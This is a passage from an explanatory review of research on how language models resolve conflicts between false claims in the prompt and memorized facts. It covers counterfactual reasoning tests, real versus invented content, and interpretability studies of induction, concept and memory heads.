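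The position of the unrelated text mattered too. Pythia-2.8B gave the in-context answer 93% of the time when the text came between the claim and the question, but 41% when it came before the claim. If the model simply copied whatever it had read most recently, one would expect more in-context answers when the claim was right next to the question. By contrast, other true statements about capitals reduced in-context answers in almost every Pythia model when placed between the claim and the question.

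Stating the false claim twice in the same words brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% in-context answers, including the 2.8B model, which had started at 29%. Further copies added little. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4, whose share of memorized answers to common questions fell from 50% to 20% when they repeated the claim once. With three sentences, restating the claim in new words left 11% memorized answers, compared with 17% for exact repetition. A supporting passage may mention the false answer more than once, so repetition could account for some of its effect.

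The most revealing change was to deny the false capital:

> The capital of Poland is not London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:

The models should now be less likely to answer "London". Fouilhé and colleagues recorded how often the models assigned a higher probability to the city in the prompt than to the other city.

| Model | Prefers London after "is London" | Prefers London after "is not London" |
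|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 96% | 97% |
| Pythia 1B | 84% | 68% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29% | 9% |
| Pythia 12B | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model preferred the city in the prompt whether the sentence asserted or denied it, so it seems to repeat a city that has just appeared. Its 96% score on the ordinary test therefore doesn't show that it treated the claim as true. Pythia-12B preferred the city in the prompt about half the time in the ordinary test, but rarely when the sentence denied it.

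The researchers also looked at where in the network the preference becomes visible. They used the logit lens, a technique that takes the residual stream after each layer and converts it into token scores as if that layer were the last. For 500 prompts per condition, they averaged the difference between the log-probabilities of the two cities' first tokens:

Δ = log P(London) − log P(Warsaw)

In every family, Δ moved clearly away from zero only in the second half of the network. That is where the preference becomes readable as a choice of words. Earlier layers may already hold the information that decides the preference, but in a form the technique can't detect.

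### The wording of the question can reverse the result

All the results on capitals so far use a prompt that ends in "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Fouilhé and colleagues tried four other endings after the same false claim: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

The post-trained Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0% of the time with the original question, 71% with the plain sentence and 95% with "Of course". This difference of 95.0 points is the largest across all 31 models in the study. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which seems to come from an earlier comparison limited to Pythia. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% with the original question to 95.2% with "Of course". The same change in wording makes two models that seemed among the most easily overridden by a prompt look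 like two of the most resistant.

Wording mattered least in GPT-2, where the best and worst endings differed by 7 to 16 points. In Pythia, the difference grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. Larger models may be better at recognizing what kind of document they are continuing. "Of course" normally introduces common knowledge, while "I learned that" fits something the writer has just read. When the prompt also included the plant-cell text, Pythia models of most sizes gave in-context answers close to 100% of the time after "I learned that", but those with 1.4 billion parameters or more did so at most 20% of the time after "Of course".

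Zhou and colleagues used the same sensitivity to make a model follow its prompt. They presented the altered passage as a statement by someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The memorization ratio of text-davinci-003, their largest model, fell from 35.2% to 11.0%. A question about Bob's opinion can sensibly be answered only from the passage, so it is no longer ambiguous whether the answer should come from the prompt or from memory. More confident wording had less effect. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, adding "Definitely" to a false statement generally made it more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but not for open ones.

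### Why do larger models follow flipped labels but resist false capitals?

Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to follow flipped labels in the prompt, but when the prompt states a false fact, larger models give more memorized answers. If size only changed how much a model relies on the prompt relative to its training, both trends should go in the same direction.

One proposal is that larger models store facts more firmly. There is good evidence that they store more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references rises predictably with model size and with a topic's frequency in training. Extra size mainly extended recall to rarer topics. Bae and colleagues report that larger models stayed closer to their stored knowledge when answering questions and writing code.

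*When Less is More* (2026) trained models to compress a passage into a short internal code, from which a separate model had to reproduce it exactly, so the passage was clearly the source to follow. Some passages contained altered facts, such as a false birthplace for Einstein. At sixteenfold compression, answers to questions about the altered facts matched the passage 83% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 compressor and 67% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Mid-sized models often did best, but the largest ones replaced more of the text with what they had learned in training.

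Firmer storage can't fully explain this, though, because larger models presumably also store the meaning of "positive" more firmly, and they still followed the flipped labels more often.

The prompts also differ in how much evidence they give. A flipped-label prompt demonstrated the new rule 32 times, while the Poland prompt makes its claim once. The repetition results fit this explanation, because a second copy of the claim removed most of the difference between Pythia sizes. The memorization ratio of text-davinci-003 also fell, from 35.2% to 7.0%, when Zhou and colleagues added up to 16 examples whose answers came from altered passages. Examples with true passages raised it to 53.3%, so the improvement came from what the examples showed. A single worked example also helped the largest PaLM model with the Redefine task.

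The third explanation is that a question about Poland's capital calls for a true answer, while a list of consistently mislabelled reviews calls for continuing the pattern. A larger model that is better at recognizing the task would then rely on memory in the first case and on the prompt in the second. The effects of "Of course" and "in Bob's opinion" show that the apparent task matters a great deal. But Qwen3-14B did not give the true answer to the original question, and in the compression experiment the largest models shifted towards stored facts even though the task was plainly to reproduce the text.

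The denial test suggests, as a fourth explanation, that small models can score well on the capitals test by copying from the prompt but can't do so on the flipped-label test. A model that only repeats "London" looks the same as one that follows the Poland prompt. A flipped-label prompt contains both "positive" and "negative" many times, so copying doesn't help a model choose between them. Small models would then seem to follow the prompt on capitals and their training on labels, without comparing the two in either case. The Pythia results support this for the smallest models, but copying explains much less about the larger ones, which responded to the word "not".

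The existing data show that part of the size trend on factual questions comes from larger models knowing more facts, and part, at least in Pythia, comes from small models copying. They don't show how much of the rest is due to firmer storage, the number of examples or the apparent task, because the flipped-label and capital experiments used different models and differed in all three respects.

An experiment could separate the effect of the amount of evidence from that of the apparent task by giving both tests to one family of base models, using only facts and labels that models of every size know. It would vary the number of false statements or flipped examples from one to 32, and present each test both as a request for the truth and as a request to follow the text. If the amount of evidence matters more, results on the two tests should change with model size in similar ways when the number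 of false statements equals the number of flipped examples. If the apparent task matters more, the trends with model size should depend on the request, however many statements or examples the prompt contains.

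## Can a model reason from a counterfactual premise?

A model can answer "London" to the Poland prompt just by repeating the city it has read. It has to do more to work out what else would be true if a false statement were true, as in this question:

> If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

The example comes from *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), which first appeared in June 2025 as *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*.

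### Two steps and two errors

The answer depends on two facts that a model learns in training: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Paris is in France. The premise changes only the second. The prompt doesn't mention where the tower is, so the model first has to retrieve Paris from its weights. It then has to use Italy instead of France as the country Paris is in. As in the capital swap, it must use one stored fact while suppressing another. Researchers call questions that chain facts together multi-hop questions, and each fact is one hop.

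A model can err by ignoring the premise and answering from memory, or by following the premise too far and ignoring what remains true. The Eiffel Tower question reveals only the first error, because a model that just repeats "Italy" answers it correctly. Two other examples from the same paper help distinguish the two errors.

| Question | Right answer | Answer that ignores the premise | Answer that repeats the premise |
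|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | France | Italy |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | French | Spain |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | France | Canada |

Questions like these also don't specify what else would change. If Paris were in Spain, its people might speak Spanish, or they might still speak French, the way many people in Barcelona speak Catalan. A "wrong" answer can therefore come from a different but reasonable reading of the premise.

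### Premises about cause and effect

Yamin and colleagues tested commercial models with premises about causes instead of places. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about cause and effect, so guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 160 counterfactual examples with written explanations.

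| What the premise does | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
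| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and almost 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than GPT-4o without fine-tuning |

The models could use causal knowledge learned in training when the premise agreed with it or was unrelated to it. They did worse when they had to add a new causal link, and no better than chance when the new link contradicted what they had learned.

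The near-chance score for GPT-5 is surprising, given how well later OpenAI models did on the Redefine test. This may be partly because the causal questions are less clear. Someone who accepts that rain makes deserts expand could still doubt that a larger desert makes cacti grow, or assume that rain waters plants as usual. The version of the prompt without step-by-step reasoning also invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. Some errors may therefore come from a different reading of the question rather than a failure to set stored knowledge aside.

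Fine-tuning helped GPT-4o most with new links and only slightly with contradictory ones. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when the premise was irrelevant, which suggests that the model had learned to use the premise whether or not it was relevant.

### Fine-tuning taught the models to copy

Developers train commercial models to give true answers, which could make the models less likely to reason from false premises. To rule this out, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. Each fact linked two items, as "country" links "Paris" and "France". The training data contained every individual fact and some of the conclusions that follow from joining two facts. Training continued until the transformers could also draw two-step conclusions that were not in the data.

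The researchers then fine-tuned the transformers on the three types of counterfactual question in the Paris table. The transformers first learned to repeat the item named in the premise. This gave them high accuracy on questions like the first in the table, where that item is always the answer. With more fine-tuning, they got better at questions like the second and worse at questions like the first. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of all three types.

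Fine-tuning did not cause problems in general. In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same transformers to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary two-step questions, and accuracy reached 100%. When the researchers mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three types of question, and it did so sooner if a special token marked those examples. A transformer can therefore learn when to use a premise and when to ignore it, at least in a small world of simple facts. However, the researchers warn that adding counterfactual examples to the original training can harm performance on factual questions.

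The small transformers relied too much on the premise, whereas the commercial models did worst when the premise contradicted their knowledge. Yamin and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to the commercial models' training for factual accuracy, but they did not compare versions of the same model with and without that training.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

An earlier study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), changed the rules of a task instead of a single fact. It altered the conditions of 11 tasks that language models could do, while keeping the reasoning procedure the same. It describes a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions, or "world", in which the model has to answer. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well when w changes. If its procedure works only under the usual conditions,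 its accuracy should fall.

Their simplest example is adding two-digit numbers in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 35 and 27, we first add 5 and 7, which makes twelve, or one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. In base 10, the answer would be 62. The model has to add columns and carry as usual, but carry at nine instead of ten.

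A model might fail because it doesn't understand what "base 9" means. To check this, Wu and colleagues used the same description of the base but asked an easier question, such as which number comes after 28 (30 in base 9). They called this a counterfactual comprehension check. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| GPT-4 in 2023 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
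| Addition, direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Addition, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, step by step with 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 passed 90% of the checks in base 9 but got only 38.6% of the sums right when reasoning step by step, so most of its errors can't be due to misunderstanding the base. The results for other models are less clear. An early version of Claude got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right with step-by-step reasoning, but it also failed more than half of the checks.

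Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures specific to base 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. The gap between base 10 and the other bases also widened with longer numbers. For four-digit sums, accuracy was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

Worked examples narrowed the gap in GPT-4's accuracy between base 10 and base 9 from about 60 percentage points to 11.5. GPT-4 could therefore do most of the base-9 sums, but often not from an instruction alone. The gains were levelling off by 16 examples, so the researchers doubt that more would close the remaining gap.

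Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of this is a failure to override training. A wrong answer of 62 would suggest that the model had ignored the base, while 64 would suggest an arithmetic slip. The researchers also acknowledge that the altered tasks may be inherently harder. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average. People might also do worse under time pressure, although the researchers expect that they could adapt with enough time.

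Two of the other tasks are closer to reasoning from a false premise. In one, the researchers rewrote the premises of 81 logic problems to contradict common sense. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%, although it could almost always tell the rewritten premises from the originals. In the other, GPT-4 had to predict the output of programs in an invented language, identical to Python except that list positions start at 1 instead of 0. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%.

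Models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the altered ones, and versions of a task that were harder under the usual rules were also harder under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore answer the question in their title by placing reasoning and reciting on a continuum, where a model can do both on the same task.

### Newer models and altered puzzles

Few later studies closely repeat this comparison. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reused the arithmetic problems with changed bases to test newer models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It split each problem into stages, such as identifying what had changed and inferring the result, and gave the models the correct output of the earlier stages.

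The models were generally good at identifying the change but less reliable at working out its consequences. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-5 scored 82.7 for the final outcome, o4-mini 80.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's accuracy in 2023. Without matching scores for base 10, we also can't tell from them whether the gap has closed.

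Smaller reasoning models still lost a lot of accuracy under changed rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. When the problems contained rules contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. Based on the models' written reasoning, the paper attributes the failures to reciting memorized knowledge.

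Other researchers alter famous puzzles. Suppose a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but the boat is large enough for all of them. One trip is enough, yet a model that has memorized the classic puzzle might still give its seven-trip solution. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), even models that reasoned before answering gave the original solution to about a fifth of the altered puzzles, which were easier. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error in a test of eleven leading models on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles.

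*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that the problem persisted. It compared real riddles with altered versions that still looked like riddles but called for a literal answer. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning for most of the altered questions, but the other eight models kept looking for a clever answer in more than a third of cases.

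Altered puzzles differ from base-9 addition because the prompt doesn't mention the change. A model may give the old solution because it misses the change, even if it could reason from the new version once someone pointed it out. The puzzles are good evidence that memory can interfere with reading a problem, but weaker evidence about whether a model can reason from an explicitly stated premise.

### Invented content and false content

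Researchers can also test reasoning by replacing real names with invented ones, so that the model has no stored answer to use. A counterfactual premise instead contradicts an answer the model has stored. Each text below could come before the question "In which country is the tower?"

| Version | Text | Answer from the text | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Paris is in France. | France | France |
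| Fictitious | The Orvel Tower is in Tisk, and Tisk is in Velmora. | Velmora | None |
| Counterfactual | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Paris is in Italy. | Italy | France |

Both altered texts require a model to join two facts, but only the counterfactual one also requires it to resist a familiar answer. If *A* is accuracy on many questions of each type, two differences separate these effects:

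- benefit of familiar content = A(real) − A(fictitious)
- cost of contradiction = A(fictitious) − A(counterfactual)

Suppose a model scores 95% on the real version, 92% on the fictitious one and 80% on the counterfactual one. Its score drops 3 points when the content is unfamiliar and another 12 when the content contradicts what it learned in training. A researcher who compared only the real and counterfactual versions would find a difference of 15 points and might attribute all of it to contradiction.

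*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tests models on two matching collections of more than 6,000 linked documents, one with real names and one with invented names. In the second, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale. Models did better with the real names, a difference the paper calls the knowledge advantage gap, and the gap remained when they could consult the documents. Both collections are needed because a low score on invented content alone could mean either that the reasoning is too hard or that the model lacks background knowledge it normally uses.

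Fictitious texts can't replace the Eiffel Tower question, though. A model hasn't learned the location of an invented tower, so the text has to supply every fact. These texts can test whether a model can reason from the prompt, but not whether it can combine a new premise with knowledge that remains true.

### How much does familiar content help?

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, made the most careful comparison of real and fictitious content. They made templates from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then created ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its names, numbers and dates.

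The replacements had to follow rules that kept each article coherent. If an article reported 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order, and lifespans had to be realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed human correction.

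Nine models answered each question with instructions to use only the document. The table gives their accuracy on all questions, in percent. The last two columns show how many percentage points each model lost on only the questions whose answers changed with the replacements. Inference questions require reasoning that isn't mainly about numbers or dates. Reading questions only require finding an answer stated in the text.

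| Model | Real content | Fictitious content | Loss on inference | Loss on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 11.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
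| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 15.7 | 6.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7%, is the largest loss for any one model and type of question. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.5 to 24.8 points. Over all questions, the models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points. These averages are smaller partly because they include questions whose answers stayed the same or that the document couldn't answer. Even a small loss can be a large relative increase in errors for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.4 points, which raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%.

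All nine models also lost accuracy on the reading questions, six of them significantly. Some of the benefit of familiar content therefore has little to do with reasoning. Familiar names may be easier to keep track of, or the models may sometimes have remembered the right answer to a question about the real article.

### The models rarely gave the stored answer

If a model recalls an answer instead of reasoning, its wrong answers about a fictitious article should often match the answers for the real one. Tighidet and colleagues found that, on questions that required reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers matched the original ones, depending on the model.

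That result is limited evidence because the fictitious articles contain no real names that could trigger memorized facts. A model is unlikely to give the dates of the Apollo program when the article is about an invented one. The researchers therefore also tested four models on counterfactual articles, which kept the real names but changed the numbers and dates to contradict facts the models might have stored. The rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

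For this second test, the researchers calculated a rate for each question and averaged over all questions, counting those with no wrong answers as zero. This makes the published rate lower than the rate among questions with wrong answers. If a model made errors on a third of the questions, a published rate of 3% would correspond to 9% on those questions, and most errors would still not be stored answers. The instruction to use only the document probably helped, since Jeripity Venkata found that models given a similar instruction almost always followed a false document.

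Some of the drop in performance on counterfactual tests may come from losing the help of familiar content. In *MemoReason*, accuracy fell even when the content was entirely invented and there was little stored knowledge to contradict it. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), summarizing earlier research, attributes the drop mainly to conflict with stored knowledge, a common explanation that these results complicate.

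It isn't clear why familiar content helps. If the reason were frequent exposure in training, articles with more common names should have shown larger losses. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for OLMo-3 7B Think, whose training text is open to researchers, and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

More reasoning improved accuracy without removing the benefit of familiar content. OLMo-3 7B Think, which reasons before answering, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real articles and by 12.6 points on fictitious ones. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 90.8% to 94.3% on real content and from 87.7% to 89.9% on fictitious content. The highest setting lowered both scores by about 1.6 points. The gap between real and fictitious content was 3.1 to 4.4 points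 across the three settings, and the differences between settings were not statistically significant.

The researchers also replaced only some of the names and values, so that real and invented facts appeared side by side. If the two interfere with each other, accuracy should be lowest for a mixture. Six of the seven models tested showed this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.9% with 80% of the items replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. But the rise from the lowest mixed score to the score with everything replaced was less than one point in every model, and the researchers did not establish that it was more than chance. For Claude, mixing therefore lowered accuracy much less than unfamiliarity did. However, the researchers chose the items to replace at random, so many of the contradictions may have been irrelevant to the question.

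## What happens inside the network when the prompt and stored knowledge meet?

Because a model's answers alone can't show which parts of the network produced them, researchers change open models while they run and see which answers change. Ablation removes an attention head's output or replaces it with an average value. Patching records a component's output on one prompt and inserts it while the model processes a different prompt. If the answer changes when only that component's output was altered, the component contributed to the answer.

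Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP. The MLP processes each token position separately, so only the heads can copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Previous research traced stored facts largely to the MLPs, though heads help retrieve them.

### Induction heads

An induction head completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again, the head completes the name with "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this together.

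1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a position with that record and finds "Dursley".
3. The head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit that earlier text brings to later predictions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads also drive most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence there was mainly correlational.

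Translation can't be literal copying, because the German "Tempel" doesn't appear in an English sentence about a temple. An attention head in layer 7 of a 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model seemed to help with translation. The model processed the same sentence in English, French and German. During the German version, the head attended to the words in the earlier versions whose meaning came next, so its attention moved out of sequence where the word order differed.

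This head also copied random sequences, so it met the researchers' definition of an induction head. But its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that specialized in literal copying. It didn't always raise the score of the right translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output. They didn't test whether removing the head would harm translation.

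### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used patching to separate heads that copy tokens from heads that copy whole words. They gave models a string of random tokens followed by a word made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the random tokens and the "w", so the model could complete the word by copying. In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy.

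They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the second "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. A head that copies one token at a time should promote only "w" there. If it also makes "ax" more likely at the next step, it is probably carrying the whole word. A head's concept-copying score is the average of this difference over 1,024 names and phrases:

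P(ax | corrupted prompt with the head patched) − P(ax | corrupted prompt)

The token-copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the very next token. In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked near the top for both token copying and concept copying. The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of the next word. In "windowpane", token heads attend to the first token, "window", and concept heads attend to the last, "ane".

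To find out what each kind of head does, the researchers gave the models a list of ten words, for example in French, followed by the start of its English translation. In other versions, the second list contained synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the words. They then replaced each top-ranked head's output with its average output on ordinary text. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
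|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

A model can copy English words by meaning or token by token, so it can still copy them after either ablation. When Llama-3-8B was asked to copy a Python loop with 32 token heads ablated, it wrote a more compact expression with the same meaning.

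The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and generally weaker for single-token words. Niu and colleagues' translation test used mostly single-token words and mostly Pythia models, so token heads may have contributed more in that test.

### A signal for the task

To translate "dog" into German, a model needs information about the task as well as the word's meaning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact signal for the task, which they call a function vector.

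To extract a task's function vector from GPT-J, the researchers recorded each attention head's average output on prompts with good examples of the task. They then gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten most influential heads, out of 448.

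Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network often let GPT-J do the task without any examples. Across six tasks, including naming capitals and translating into French, its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

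The vector appears to trigger the task and leave later layers to find the answer, since adding it in late layers had much less effect. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models but could not get the Gemma 3 models to perform tasks with them.

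Feucht and colleagues compared the two signals in Llama-2-7B. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they instead inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English.

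Token translation therefore seems to combine a signal for the word, a signal for the task and a stored link to the German word.

### Translation with much less copying

If induction heads underlie most in-context learning, a model that barely learns to copy should also do badly at other tasks that rely on examples in the prompt. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, HAPAX, they left 31.7% of the tokens out of the training loss because an induction head could have predicted them from a repeated sequence. HAPAX still received these tokens as input but was not trained to predict them.

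HAPAX's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for the attention pattern of an induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

The researchers also tested both models on 34 tasks that require a model to supply the answer from its weights, including naming capitals and eight kinds of word translation. The difference between the models was statistically significant on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers were copied from examples that happened to contain the answer. When the researchers prevented this, HAPAX did better on 26 of 28. Concept heads and function-vector heads still developed in HAPAX.

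A stricter version excluded 52.5% of tokens, and its accuracy at repetition was 89% lower. It beat the ordinary model on only 7 of 24 tasks, but on 16 of 26 when the examples never contained the answer. Sahin and colleagues point out that excluding so many tokens also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. The main comparison in the 2025 preprint of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* used one training run for each model, so it doesn't show how much the results vary by chance.

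HAPAX makes it less likely that translation builds on copying. The timing in Niu and colleagues' study might suggest that it does, since copying appeared early in Pythia's training and translation improved much later. HAPAX also suggests that a model's copying score is a poor guide to how well it can follow the pattern of a translation prompt.

### Memory heads and in-context heads

In the Poland prompt, copying leads to London and recall leads to Warsaw. Yu and colleagues looked for heads in Pythia-1.4B that favored one city or the other. Multiplying a head's output by the network's final matrix shows how much the head adds directly to each city's score:

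preference of head h = score added to London − score added to Warsaw

They calculated this for all 384 heads on 200 prompts. The model had answered half of the prompts with the memorized city and half with the in-context one. From the heads with consistent preferences, they chose a memory head in layer 15 and an in-context head in layer 19. They then multiplied each chosen head's output by a factor α. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's output, and a negative value reverses its effect.

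Setting the memory head's factor α to −0.7 raised the share of in-context answers over the full set of prompts from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share of memorized answers from 43% to 4%. The model also no longer favored memorized answers for common countries. Because the factor is negative, the head made Warsaw less likely, so the result overstates the effect of simply removing the head.

Steering the model towards memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since stored facts also depend on the MLPs.

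The memory head seems to specialize in geography rather than in favoring memorized answers over the prompt. Many of the tokens it promotes most strongly are geographical terms. On a dataset of facts about many subjects, the same settings reduced both memorized and in-context answers and produced more invalid ones.

Research on factual recall when the prompt doesn't contradict stored knowledge fits this interpretation. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that moves the country's name to the position where the model answers, and whose weights link some countries to their capitals. A second head also moves the country's name but doesn't have these links. It is active in many tasks, including some that rely only on the prompt, and mostly amplifies whichever answer is already strong.

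*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) claimed more generally that later layers contain memory heads and context heads, and that conflicts arise where their outputs merge. It reported that removing one kind or the other increased the use of memory by 44.0% and the use of the prompt by 38.5%.

### Recall can win by suppressing the copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the conflict with 10,000 prompts about many subjects, such as:

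> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, favored the false answer in 96% of cases. The two most important heads supporting "Apple" attended to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to promote "Apple" directly. The researchers had expected such heads to get their information from "iPhone".

Strengthening these heads' attention to "Google" should therefore favor the true answer. When the researchers multiplied that attention by five, the true answer outscored the false one in 50% of cases, up from 4%. This changed only two of the 33,264 attention values in the network. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three values raised that rate from 30% to 50%.

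*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings but found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could recall without the false sentence, but GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000. Many product names also contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". After Dotsinski and colleagues removed the facts that GPT-2 couldn't recall, the effect was still large, with the true answer's share rising from 5.0% to 46.2%. However, the true answer became the more common one in only three subject categories, and two of those were cars and computers, where the product name often contains the answer.

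Changing the prompt worked about as well as changing the attention heads. When a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" replaced the repeated sentence, 49.8% of GPT-2's answers were true, with no change to the heads. The repetition had encouraged the model to finish the sentence the same way again.

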